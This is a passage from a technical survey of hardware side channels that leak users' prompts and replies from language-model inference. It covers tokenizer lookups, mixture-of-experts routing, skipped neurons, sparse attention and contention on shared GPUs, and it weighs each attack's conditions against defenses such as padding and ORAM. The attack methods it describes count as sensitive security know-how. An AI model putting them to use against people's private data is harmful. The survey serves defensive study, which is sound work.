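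Gemma 3 4B was the exception. This small model processes prompts fast enough to use up 48 copies of the tables per second, but the machine could reshuffle fewer than 14. With prompts longer than 16,000 words, the model took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long to start replying as it did without protection.

The copies take up between 1.2 and 2.4 GB of extra memory, which is a lot for a laptop but not for a server. The detokenizer is much easier to protect. It makes one lookup per token, every few tens of milliseconds, so OTRO can use a simple tree ORAM. The ORAM needed 50 to 68 MB and changed the time between tokens by less than 1%. The same method would probably stop the attack of Weiss and colleagues on personal computers, with little overhead.

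The tokenizer could also run on a GPU with its own protected memory, where the host can't see the lookups. Lee and colleagues rejected this option because their GPU tokenizer was too slow, but *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* describes a much faster one, so the option is worth reconsidering.

### What OTRO still reveals

OTRO hides which entries the tokenizer reads, but the host can still see the prompt's length and count the lookups. To measure how much this reveals, Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows that the prompt is one of 20,000 real ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Identifying the prompt takes 14.29 bits of information. Its length in bytes provides 8.75 of them, which leaves about 46 candidates on average (geometric mean). Adding the exact number of lookups reduces this to about three.

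OTRO therefore makes dummy lookups until the total number of lookups is a multiple of 1,600. The count then gives the attacker only another 0.01 bits of information, so the attacker is back to about 46 candidates. The dummy lookups take at most 92 milliseconds, much of which overlaps with the GPU's work.

A prompt's length can still help identify it if the attacker has a list of likely prompts. For prompts of more than 500 bytes, knowing the length narrowed the 20,000 candidates to about two. An attacker without such a list would learn far less, since very many texts have the same length. Padding prompts to a few standard lengths would help, but would waste some computation.

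The measurements don't cover another leak. While the tokenizer joins the pieces of a word, it keeps them in a small working area that OTRO doesn't protect, and the accesses there can reveal the word's length and how many tokens it became. Lee and colleagues say that the attacker already knows this from the length of the input. That seems to overstate what the attacker knows, because the total length doesn't give the length of each word. In earlier work on encrypted network traffic, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed replies from the lengths of their tokens, so a list of word lengths could help an attacker. Closing this leak would require a tokenizer that does the same amount of work for every word, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work.

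## Expert selection in mixture-of-experts models

Hiding the tokenizer's lookups doesn't protect a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, because its main computation also depends on the text. Each token passes through only a few of a layer's feed-forward networks, called experts, and the choice depends on the token and the text before it. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes MoE as the dominant approach to scaling language models, because a model can have a trillion parameters but use about as much computation as a much smaller dense one.

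### How a model chooses its experts

Each MoE layer has a small network called a router, or gate, which gives every expert a score for the current token. The token then goes through the *k* experts with the highest scores. In the notation of Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, the layer turns a token's vector *u* into

*h* = *u* + Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ(*u*)

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th expert and the sum covers only the *k* chosen experts. The weights *g*ᵢ come from a softmax over their scores. The other experts don't run at all.

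DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model that Ding and colleagues attacked, has 26 of these layers. Each layer has 64 experts and sends each token through six of them, so the number of possible choices per layer is

64! / (6! × 58!) = 74,974,368

or about 26 bits of information. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only about 17 bits, so a single layer's choice could in principle be enough.

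Real routing carries less information than uniformly random routing would, because models use some combinations of experts far more than others. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that chooses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Uniform choices would give about 15 bits per layer, or 363 bits in total. The measured total was at most 206 bits, or about 8.6 per layer. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes 17.6 bits, so one layer is usually not enough, but several together could be, even though their choices carry overlapping information and partly reflect the surrounding text.

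### Expert load and expert sequence

During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs each expert once on its group, so a spy can learn at most how many tokens each expert received. Ding and colleagues call this the *expert load*. With a 50-token prompt, each layer of DeepSeek-V2 Lite makes 300 assignments, an average of 4.7 per expert. The load shows which experts received unusually many tokens, but not the tokens' order.

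During decode, the model processes one token at a time, so the six experts that run in each layer are the ones selected for that token. The record of these experts is the *expert sequence*, and it reveals much more than the load.

To check that routing depends on content, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V2 Lite 100 prompts about each of several illnesses and used a t-test to compare the load on each expert. They counted an expert as different if its t-value was above 4.5, which would rarely happen by chance for even one of the model's 1,664 experts. They found 353 different experts between the common cold and hemophilia, but only 85 between liver cancer and colon cancer, which are closer in meaning. Generated tokens followed the same pattern, with 333 experts differing between "I" and a semicolon but only 87 between the digits 1 and 2.

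### Four channels

Ding and colleagues built two side channels for CPUs and two for GPUs and tested them on a computer with a 12-core AMD Ryzen Threadripper Pro processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

On a CPU, the experts run one after another, and an expert with more tokens takes longer. The spy uses cache occupancy to detect when each expert starts and finishes, and estimates that expert's load from the time in between.

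*Pageout+Reload* recovers the sequence of experts a model uses when it runs on a CPU. It resembles Flush+Reload but works on pages of main memory, because the processor's cache is too small to keep a trace of every expert that ran. The spy asks the operating system to move one page of each expert's weights out of memory, lets the model generate a token, and then times a read of each page. A quick read means the model brought the page back into memory to use that expert.

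On a GPU, the spy can get an expert's load from *performance counters*, which developers use to find out why a program is slow, rather than from the cache. A GPU processes an expert's tokens in parallel, using more threads when there are more tokens. NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight, reports the number of threads. In the demonstrated attack, the spy reads this number for one function that runs exactly once per expert. Nsight also identifies the program that started each piece of work, so other programs don't distort the measurement.

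The last channel uses the GPU's TLB to recover the sequence of experts. Neighboring experts can share a TLB entry, so the spy sometimes reports an unused expert that sits between two active ones.

| Channel | Hardware | Information | Accuracy | Slowdown of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache occupancy | CPU | Expert load | 0.901 correlation | 1.2% |
| Pageout+Reload | CPU | Expert sequence | 99.2% of experts | 4.4% |
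| Performance counters | GPU | Expert load | 0.993 correlation | 7.9% |
| TLB | GPU | Expert sequence | 94.3% of experts | 5.0% |

*GATEBLEED* (2025) describes another CPU channel, which arises because Intel's matrix-multiplication unit powers down when idle. An attack using this channel identified with 100% accuracy which of two experts had run, but the test used a small custom model in which one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. Experts in the same layer of DeepSeek-V2 Lite are the same size, so they would be much harder to tell apart this way.

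### What the attacks recovered

Most of the results in *MoEcho* don't come from these channels. The researchers added code to the models that recorded the expert choices directly, which shows what an attacker with perfect measurements could learn. They then ran two of their four attacks through real side channels, on DeepSeek-V2 Lite:

| Target | Instrumented code | CPU side channel | GPU side channel |
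|---|---|---|---|
| Private details in health prompts | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens in the model's reply | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The first row gives the share of correct guesses, and the second gives the share of tokens recovered exactly.

The 99.8% figure applies to an easy case, in which the prompts were synthetic health records made by filling in short templates that the attacker already knew. With instrumented code, the attack identified the illness, out of 116 possibilities, in 99.9% of these prompts. On free-form text, it was right for only 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones, compared with the 0.9% expected from guessing. The researchers didn't report a side-channel test on free-form prompts.

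The attack's success also depends on the model. For the same free-form prompts, it identified 74.4% and 94.5% of illnesses on Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts per layer, but less than 10% on TinyMixtral, which has four. TinyMixtral uses two experts at a time, so each layer has only six possible pairs.

The attack on replies recovers much more of the text, and it worked almost as well through the CPU channel as with instrumented code. However, the decoder was trained and tested on the same kind of text. With instrumented code, a decoder trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another was between 67.8% and 86.3% accurate. Training on all three raised accuracy back above 91%.

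Some errors also changed important details. In the published examples, "Four Seasons Hotel" became "Sixhour Hotel" and 1999 became 1989. An attacker would learn the subject and most of the wording but couldn't rely on every name or number.

The other two attacks targeted images given to DeepSeek-VL2, a model that handles both images and text, and used only instrumented code. The first guessed 40 yes-or-no facial attributes with an average accuracy of 85.3%. That average overstates the attack's success, because some attributes, such as baldness, are rare enough that always answering "no" would score well. On the harder task of identifying the person, the attack picked the right one of 300 celebrities 25% of the time. The second used the expert load to help fill in the hidden part of a masked face, which made the result somewhat closer to the original.

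### A better decoder

*MoEcho* used logistic regression to turn expert sequences into text. Nuriyev and Kulp tested stronger methods on more varied text from the web. They ran 100 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b in passages of 32 tokens and recorded the experts chosen for each token. A small neural network that decoded each token separately correctly recovered 63.1% of the tokens in new text. A transformer that decoded all 32 together recovered 91.2%, because it could use the rest of the passage to resolve ambiguous tokens.

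The decoder in this test received an error-free record of the experts selected for every token in all 24 layers, without using a side channel. Replacing some of the selections with random ones reduced its accuracy, but it still recovered some of the text.

The *MoEcho* channels give only totals during prefill, so the new decoder wouldn't help recover prompts from them. It could help recover replies. It could also help someone who hosts part of a model that runs across several machines, because that host might see the routing of every token, including those in the prompt.

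### When would the attacks work?

For the CPU channels, the spy must share a core with the model. Ding and colleagues also assume that both programs share a software library such as Transformers. But sharing the library's code wouldn't be enough for Pageout+Reload, which times access to pages that hold the experts' weights. The two programs would also have to share the model's data, as in Gao and colleagues' attack on embedding tables, so loading the model into private memory should stop Pageout+Reload too. The TLB channel has a similar requirement, since the spy reads the model's weights on the GPU, and separate GPU programs normally have their own copies.

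The attacker needs another copy of the model to learn which experts it selects for which text. A copy is easy to get if the model is open. Recording 10,000 prompts took about an hour, and recording the replies in all three datasets took 193 hours, but an attacker has to do this only once for each model.

Other programs also interfere with the measurements. With three more copies of the model running on the same machine, Pageout+Reload identified 81.4% of the active experts, down from 99.2%, and the TLB channel identified 68.3%, down from 94.3%. The paper doesn't report how much text an attacker could recover at those rates.

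Serving several users in one batch would probably be a bigger problem for the attacker. If a layer processed one token from each of 32 users, and each token used six of the 64 experts at random, about 96% of the experts would be active, so knowing which experts ran would reveal almost nothing about any one user. The number of tokens per expert would still carry some information, but only as a total for all 32 users. The attack on replies is therefore most plausible when a model serves one person at a time.

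Weiss and colleagues list the need for an MoE model among the special conditions that limit earlier attacks. This limit matters less as more models use MoE, though many small models that people run at home are still dense.

### Timing a GPU without its counters

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao et al., 2026) showed that an attacker on the same GPU can learn something about routing without performance counters or access to the model's memory. The target was an AI agent whose hidden instructions told it either to ask the user before taking an important action or to act first and ask afterward. These instructions affect the routing of later tokens, and therefore how long the model takes to process a task. The attacker repeatedly timed a small computation of their own, which slowed down whenever the model was using the GPU.

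The agent used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open MoE model, on an NVIDIA A100. In the main test, the spy identified the right instruction 94.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could usually do so even when both instructions led to the same decision, so the agent's visible behavior wouldn't have revealed the answer.

The conditions favored the attack, since the spy knew both possible instructions and the exact task, had already timed the task under each instruction, and averaged two requests. The attack also raised the median request time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. It recovered only one yes-or-no fact, so the result isn't evidence that GPU timing could reveal a whole prompt.

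The software also ran each expert separately. Faster serving software often combines the experts into a fixed series of GPU operations. When Fu and colleagues examined vLLM, all 360 decode steps they recorded launched the same 216 operations. Combining the experts this way should make the timing attack harder and would interfere with the performance-counter method in *MoEcho*, which needs a separate operation for each expert. But the test covered decode, while the timing attack observed prefill. Combining the experts also doesn't hide which weights the model reads.

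### When routing leaks through a shared batch

Some MoE models use *expert-choice routing*, in which each expert chooses tokens instead of each token choosing experts. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this routing can reveal one user's prompt to another user without hardware measurements.

Each expert takes the *K* tokens with the highest scores from the whole batch, where

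*K* = *B* × *L* × *γ* / *N*

for *B* sequences of length *L*, *N* experts, and an average of *γ* experts per token. With 32 sequences of 40 tokens, eight experts and *γ* = 1, each expert takes 160 tokens. Since these places are limited, one user's tokens can push out another's.

The attacker recovers the victim's message one token at a time. They submit the part they already know, followed by a guess at the next token, along with other text chosen to fill all but one of an expert's places. If the guess is right, it gets exactly the same score as the victim's token, and their order in the batch decides which gets the last place. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the guess before the victim's message and then after it, and checks whether the routing of the guess changes.

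The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries per token. But the experiment used only the first two layers of Mixtral, an open MoE model, modified to use expert-choice routing and to round some values so that ties would occur. The messages contained only lowercase letters and spaces, which left 27 possible guesses for each character. The attacker also had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could make the victim's message appear in it repeatedly.

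To interpret each result, the attacker had to consider up to 65,536 possible routes through the two layers, and each additional layer would multiply that number by 256. Yona and colleagues say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems. They recommend either preventing one user's data from affecting another's routing, which removes the leak, or adding randomness to the routing or batch order.

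### Hiding which experts run

Ding and colleagues suggest restricting access to performance counters, precise timers and the system call that moves pages out of memory. They also suggest running the experts in a random order, adding noise to the router during training, or using fewer specialized experts, but they didn't test any of these defenses. A random order would make it harder to match a period of activity to an expert, but it wouldn't stop Pageout+Reload, which identifies experts by their place in memory.

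Operators should also protect any routing records they keep, which Nuriyev and Kulp recommend treating as carefully as the text itself. These records can also expose private training data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they help identify the examples used to fine-tune a model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, adding routing records to the model's ordinary outputs raised the share of these examples detected by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding noise to the records reduced this gain only by making the records less accurate.

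A more direct defense is to give every expert the same amount of work by padding with dummy tokens. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured the overhead for a DNA model that uses two of eight experts per layer for each token. Without padding, the expert loads were enough to identify which of 16 organism groups a sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy. Padding every expert to match the busiest one in its layer reduced accuracy to 8.9%, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, and increased the number of token slots by 38%. Full padding removed the leak but needed 2.71 times as many slots.

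Fu and colleagues also tested padding. They replayed a model's routing on a separate programmable chip and measured the chip's power use. Padding the activity to a constant level reduced their attack to roughly chance but slightly more than doubled the number of active cycles.

These measurements suggest that padding is practical for prompts, where most experts already process some tokens. It adds much more computation when generating a reply to a single user. DeepSeek-V2 Lite would have to run all 64 experts for every token instead of six, which would multiply the computation in those experts by 10.7 and remove most of the benefit of using an MoE model.

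## Skipped neurons and sparse attention

A model without experts can leak in a similar way if its software skips inactive neurons or earlier tokens that seem irrelevant.

### Why software skips neurons

The feed-forward formula can be written as a sum over neurons:

FFN(*x*) = Σ max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ + *b*₂

Here *w*ᵢ holds the weights going into neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ holds the weights coming out of it. If the neuron's value is zero, *v*ᵢ contributes nothing to the sum, so the software doesn't need to read *v*ᵢ. It can also skip *w*ᵢ if it can predict that the value will be zero. *Deja Vu* (2023) made this prediction with small neural networks and ran models more than twice as fast as FasterTransformer, then a leading program for running models.

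*PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to personal computers. In OPT-30B, an older open model, 97% of the neurons are inactive for an average token. PowerInfer keeps the neurons that are often active ("hot" neurons) on the GPU and leaves the rest ("cold" neurons) to the CPU. On a single consumer graphics card, it generated text up to 11.69 times as fast as llama.cpp.

OPT models use ReLU, the max function in the formula above, which outputs exact zeros. The smoother functions in most current models almost never output exact zeros, but software can still set the smallest values to zero and skip those neurons. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many values they could remove before a model lost 1% of its accuracy, and found that they could generally remove more from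 larger models.

Models can also learn to work with fewer neurons. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) retrained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to use only 15–25% of their neurons for each token. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The method is meant for models that run on a user's own device, so skipped neurons may become more common there.

### From page faults to a record of neurons

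Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The attacker is a hostile host that uses the page-fault channel and a copy of the public model. The attack doesn't rely on the embedding table, which the researchers assume is already protected.

Page faults normally give only a coarse view of memory, but a neuron's outgoing weights are large. In Llama-2-7b, they are 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8 KiB, which fills two pages. A fault on either page shows that the neuron was active. Compressing the weights from the two bytes used in the tests to four bits each would shrink them to about 2 KiB per neuron, so two neurons would share a page and the host would learn only that at least one of them was active.

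The host first has to find these pages. It supplies the virtual machine's disk, so it can detect when the machine loads the weights from the model file and then use page faults to trace them to their location in protected memory.

The attack also needs a separate record for each token, but it detects only the first read of a page after each block, so it also watches pages of program code that PowerInfer runs at fixed points while processing each token. The host uses faults on those pages to identify where one token ends and the next begins, and then blocks the neurons' pages again. PowerInfer handles a prompt's tokens one after another in this step, so the record preserves their order, whereas the attacks on expert selection reveal only totals for the whole prompt.

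Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the model by 33% to 114%, which a user might notice. Jo and colleagues therefore watched no more than about 100 neurons in their main tests. They chose the first layer because its neurons respond most directly to the current token, while later layers mix in more of the surrounding text.

Some neurons are much more informative than others. If a neuron is active for a share *p* of tokens, knowing whether it was active provides on average

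*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. A neuron that is active half the time provides one bit, the maximum. One that is active for 1.48% of tokens, the lowest average among the models that the researchers profiled, provides only about 0.11 bits. The attack starts with the most informative neuron and repeatedly adds whichever one contributes the most new information. A neuron that always fires together with one already on the list would add nothing.

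Fifteen neurons can form 32,768 on-off patterns, slightly more than the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary. Telling all the tokens apart by pattern alone therefore takes at least 15 neurons, and 15 would be enough only if each provided a full bit of information independent of the others.

### Testing candidate tokens

The attacker reconstructs the text later, on their own computer. Suppose they have already recovered "Is asthma" and want the next token. They run their copy of the model on those words to rank every token in the vocabulary by likelihood. The top candidates might be " a", " contagious" and " hereditary". They run the candidates through the model's first layer in that order and check which monitored neurons each one activates. They add the first candidate whose pattern matches the record exactly to the text, then repeat the process for the next token.

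The ranking helps choose between tokens that can produce the same pattern. It also saves time, since the right token is usually near the top of the list. The first token of a prompt is harder to recover because there is no earlier text to rank the candidates by.

Jo and colleagues tested five models on five sets of prompts, including medical questions, legal cases and airline reviews. They measured accuracy with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, where 1 means a perfect match. With 100 neurons monitored, BLEU was above 0.95 for every model and every set. Monitoring between 15 and 100 neurons slowed the models by 3.7% to 7.2%.

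Text with a high BLEU score can still contain a serious error. In one example with 40 neurons, the attack produced "19 April 2001" instead of "19 April 1984", and in another with 30 neurons it produced "September" instead of "November". The words after each mistake were still correct. An attacker can't use a language model to determine which of several dates is right, so the attack depends most on the neurons there. More neurons should make such errors rarer.

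The tests didn't use PowerInfer quite as its developers intended. The researchers ran the whole model on the CPU and turned off the predictor, partly because it made the models less accurate. Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b don't produce exact zeros, so for these models they changed PowerInfer to drop the smallest half of the values in each layer. The results for these two models therefore show what would leak if software skipped neurons this way, not that they leak in ordinary use. Each user also had their own virtual machine, so the host never had to separate several users' tokens.

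### When the attacker sees less

Companies often adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Jo and colleagues added LoRA weights to each model's attention layers and hid those weights from the attacker, who used the public model to reconstruct the text.

They also tested a setup closer to PowerInfer's normal one, in which the more active half of the neurons in each layer ran on a GPU that the host couldn't observe. The results, on airline reviews, were:

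| Model | BLEU with private LoRA weights | BLEU with half the neurons on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ReluLLaMA-7B, Llama-2-7b, Gemma-7b | At least 0.98 (200 neurons) | 1.00 (50 neurons) |
| Nemotron-3-8B | At least 0.98 (200 neurons) | 0.90 (400 neurons) |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.91 (400 neurons) | 0.03 (400 neurons) |

Private LoRA weights therefore gave little protection, but the training was light and changed only the attention layers. Retraining the whole model on a lot of private data might change the first layer enough to cause more mismatches.

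Moving half the neurons to a GPU stopped the attack on OPT-6.7b almost completely, because its neurons are so rarely active that the less active half reveals almost nothing. In Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, dropping the smallest half of the values leaves the average neuron active about half the time, so even the less active neurons are informative. This difference works against the attacker, because the models that gain the most from PowerInfer are very sparse ones like OPT. Operators still shouldn't rely on this protection, since ReluLLaMA-7B also produces exact zeros and leaked everything.

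Skipping zeros can also change how long a calculation takes. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) studied small classifiers that look up private records before answering. It used the response time, the model's answer and some non-sensitive details to infer which of ten surgical procedures was in a patient's record, and was right 61% of the time on an Intel processor and 70% on an NVIDIA A100. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but some of the improvement probably came from the answer and the other details rather than the timing. *FeatureBleed* didn't test language models, whose response times also vary with the length of the reply.

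### Fetching only some of the KV cache

Sparse attention saves work on long texts. Instead of comparing the current token's query *q* with the keys of all earlier tokens, the software first chooses a small set *S* of those tokens and then computes

*u* = softmax(*qK*ₛᵀ)*V*ₛ

where *K*ₛ and *V*ₛ contain only the keys and values of the tokens in *S*. The software has to fetch those entries from the KV cache, so its memory reads show which earlier tokens the model considered relevant.

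Some versions of sparse attention can be added to an existing model, while others are part of its training (*LiteTopK*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a trained version called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention step then fetches only the entries with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), 2,048 tokens are selected, about 1.6% of a 128K-token text. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use the same mechanism.

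The indexer in this design scores all the earlier tokens, so the leak should come mainly from the fetching step. Newer designs may leak during both scoring and fetching. *AttentionIndex* (2026) found that scoring and selection took 53% of the time to process a million-token prompt on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% on GLM-5.3. It reduces this time by scoring only a limited set of candidates for each query, which would make the indexer's reads depend on the text.

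### Spying on attention from the same GPU

Chen and colleagues designed an attack called SparLeak against a service that puts the same public instructions, or *system prompt*, before every user's question. The service keeps the KV data for these instructions in the same place in GPU memory. The user's question is private, but it affects which parts of the instructions the model attends to. In one example, two questions differed only in whether the patient had asthma or obesity, and the model attended to noticeably different parts of the same 2,000-token text.

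The spy program runs on the same unpartitioned GPU. During prefill, it uses Invalidate+Compare to estimate the total number of times the model reads each page of the system prompt's KV data. During decode, it uses the GPU's TLB to detect whether the model reads each of these pages for each new token.

A page holds the data of many tokens, so both lists are too coarse to identify individual tokens. The attack uses regularities in sparse attention to estimate what happened within each page. When a page has a high total, a few of its tokens usually account for most of the reads, while reads on a page with a low total are spread more evenly. During decode, selected tokens tend to cluster, so a page surrounded by other active pages probably contains several of them. A small neural network then predicts the private information from these estimates.

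This step can't recover information that is missing from the page data, but it makes the data easier for the network to use. The table gives the share of correct guesses for some of the ten attributes that Chen and colleagues tested, averaged over three models and three types of sparse attention:

| Attribute of the question | Possible values | Page data alone | With the estimation step |
|---|---|---|---|
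| Patient's illness | 60 | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Patient's blood type | 8 | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| Patient's gender | 2 | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 72.9% | 87.3% |
| Location in a legal question | 20 | 71.3% | 87.1% |

Across all ten attributes, the attack success rate averaged 90.9% for the full attack and about 75% with page data alone, but it varied widely. On LLaMA3-8B, the attack identified the blood type 99.8% of the time when the model selected tokens with a learned method, but only 55.2% of the time when it used a method based on the size of its internal values. Overall, the learned methods leaked the most, possibly because they pick out the relevant tokens more accurately.

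For replies, the ASR is the share of tokens recovered correctly, which averaged 87.3%.

### The conditions SparLeak needs

The attack requires a fixed system prompt because it compares how different questions use the same text. If each user had a different system prompt, or if the service moved the KV data for every request, the attacker's earlier measurements would no longer apply. Many services reuse their system prompts, but the attacker must also know what the prompt says.

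The attack also needs a lot of preparation. An attacker with a copy of the model needs about an hour to run 5,000 questions and 13 to 20 hours to run 2,000 to 3,000 replies. The spy must also find out, on the target GPU, which of its pages compete with the victim's. An attacker without a copy can send questions to the real service while spying on it. This worked almost as well in the tests, with average success rates of 90.97% for attributes and 86.65% for reply tokens.

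The private information came from narrow sets of possibilities. The researchers made the medical test questions by putting patient details into templates. For replies, the attack could choose only among tokens from a list based on its practice data, so it could never recover an unusual name missing from that list.

Memory page size may be a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues tested the attack with 5 to 20 tokens per page. By the KV cache formula, LLaMA3-8B needs 4 KiB per token in each layer, so a 64 KiB page would hold 16 tokens, within that range. But GPU pages are often 2 MiB, enough for 512 tokens. The whole system prompt would then fit on about four pages per layer, so the spy would get far less detail.

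The spy must also detect these reads among much heavier traffic through the same GPU cache. At two bytes per number, an 8-billion-parameter model reads about 16 GB of weights for each new token, while fetching a tenth of a 2,000-token prompt adds only about 26 MB. Yet the measured attack was only about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than one given a perfect record of the selected tokens. An independent test would help show whether this surprisingly small gap holds on other systems.

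Processing other users' requests in the same batch would add more noise, because they would all read the same system prompt. Long texts limit this protection because they leave room for fewer users. *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that the test machine could handle only six requests at once with 128K-token texts and two with 195K-token texts.

Chen and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, not the large DeepSeek and GLM models. DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects 2,048 tokens, so it would select every token in a shorter text, and the selection would reveal nothing. A 2,000-token system prompt with a brief question, as in the example above, would be roughly at that limit. The larger models also usually need several data-center GPUs, which an operator is less likely to share with strangers.

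### Reading everything

The surest defense is to stop skipping computations. Based on *Deja Vu*, Jo and colleagues say that doing this in feed-forward layers would give up as much as a twofold speedup. The loss could be greater on a personal computer, where PowerInfer gains much more speed by splitting the neurons between the GPU and CPU.

Software can stop skipping neurons without changing the model's output. With ReLU, reading an inactive neuron's weights and multiplying them by zero gives the same result as not reading them. For models trained to use fewer neurons, the software can compute all of them and then set the unselected ones to zero. Yin and Li did this during training and note that it produces exactly the same output as skipping.

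The same approach should work for sparse attention. The software could fetch every KV entry but give the unselected ones a weight of zero. This would take much more work for long texts. With 128K tokens, it would fetch 64 times as many entries as DeepSeek Sparse Attention normally does. Switching to full attention would take about as much work, and it might also worsen the answers of a model trained to use only selected tokens.

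Running the whole model on a GPU with protected memory would also stop the page-fault attack. Jo and colleagues object that very sparse models often run more efficiently with part of the work on a CPU, and that CPU-only protection can be cheaper. For a model with little sparsity, the GPU is probably the better choice.

Asher and colleagues propose padding their classifiers' responses so that they all take the same time. This slowed the classifiers by an average of 7.24%, whereas turning off zero-skipping would have doubled the response time. Padding hides only the timing, so it wouldn't stop a host that can see which memory pages the model accesses.

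### Moving the neurons

The order of the neurons in the sum doesn't affect the result, so an operator can shuffle their weights within the model file. If the file is also encrypted, the host can no longer match pages to neurons. Encryption alone isn't enough because it leaves the weights in their usual places.

This defense adds almost no overhead while the model is running, but Jo and colleagues point out that the shuffled order stays the same from one request to the next. An attacker who can send prompts could learn the new order from the pages that each prompt touches. Even without sending prompts, a host that observes for long enough might be able to match pages to neurons by how often each one is active, much as letter frequencies reveal a simple substitution cipher. Shuffling again at every restart would limit how much data the host could collect on any one order.

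Oblivious RAM would properly hide which neurons are used, but it is very slow. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster alternative for training networks with very wide output layers inside Intel TDX. The method groups similar neurons and uses oblivious sorting to fetch the relevant groups without revealing which they are. It was 13 to 470 times faster than a version that used Path ORAM.

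That is still much too slow for a chatbot. With 44 processor threads, the smallest test took 248 seconds for a batch of 32 examples, or almost eight seconds each. Training takes more computation than answering a question, but a language model would have to select neurons in dozens of layers for every token. Reading all the weights would almost certainly be faster.

### Adding random selections

For sparse attention, Chen and colleagues tested a defense that replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. They measured the quality of the replies with ROUGE, which scores how much a text has in common with a reference answer. The ASR here is the average of the results for attributes and reply tokens, on financial questions:

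| Model | No defense: ASR / ROUGE | 10% replaced: ASR / ROUGE | 30% replaced: ASR / ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 89.5% / 0.43 | 85.4% / 0.38 | 76.2% / 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 90.1% / 0.48 | 84.9% / 0.35 | 72.7% / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% / 0.42 | 87.3% / 0.37 | 76.0% / 0.26 |

Replacing tokens reduces output quality too much for the protection it provides. Replacing 30% of the tokens in LLaMA3-8B cut its ROUGE score by two-thirds, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

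Quality falls because random tokens take the place of useful ones. The software could instead keep all the useful tokens, fetch some extra entries and ignore their contents. Chen and colleagues suggest such dummy reads but didn't measure them. The replies would stay the same, but memory traffic would increase. Random dummy reads might still not hide much, because the pages the model actually uses would stand out over many tokens. Fetching the same pages every time would hide the selection completely, but only if those pages included everything the model might select, which would bring back most of the memory traffic of full attention.

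## Contention between users of shared GPUs and servers

To spy on expert selection or sparse attention, an attacker must observe the model's memory in detail. A customer who rents another GPU in the same server, or a separate part of the same GPU, can observe much less. But this customer still shares some hardware with the customer running the model, and when both use it at once, each waits longer. An attacker can detect this competition, called contention, by timing its own work.

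Programs on the same GPU can share its L2 cache, TLBs and driver. GPUs in the same server may be connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, and usually reach the CPU over PCIe. They may also share a controller for host memory (the CPU's main memory). When one program evicts another's entries from a cache or TLB, the other program's next access takes longer. Competing requests have to queue on a link, in the driver or at a memory controller.

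These attacks vary a lot in seriousness. In a *covert channel*, two cooperating programs communicate secretly, one by causing delays and the other by timing them. This proves that information can cross the boundary between programs, but not that an ordinary program leaks anything. An attack is more serious if a spy can learn what another customer is running, or the length of a prompt or reply. Recovering the text itself would be the most serious result, but none of the attacks in this section has done that with a language model.

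### From one GPU to another

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) presented the first cache attack between separate GPUs. The attack ran on NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs, where a program on one GPU can use another's memory over NVLink. The GPU that holds the data caches it, not the GPU that requested it. A spy program on GPU B can therefore allocate memory on GPU A, fill sets of A's L2 cache with data from that memory, and run Prime+Probe on A's cache from B.

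The spy identified with 99.91% accuracy which of six common GPU programs was running. In a second test, the victim was a small network learning to recognize handwritten digits. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512. Both results identify a workload from a short list of possibilities on a machine with little other activity, so they probably show the attack at its best.

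Dutta and colleagues suggested monitoring NVLink for suspicious traffic or dividing each GPU's cache between users. NVIDIA's newer GPUs could already divide the cache this way, but the P100 couldn't. *NVBleed* (2025) later reported another leak on NVLink, through performance counters that ordinary users can read.

### What Multi-Instance GPU separates

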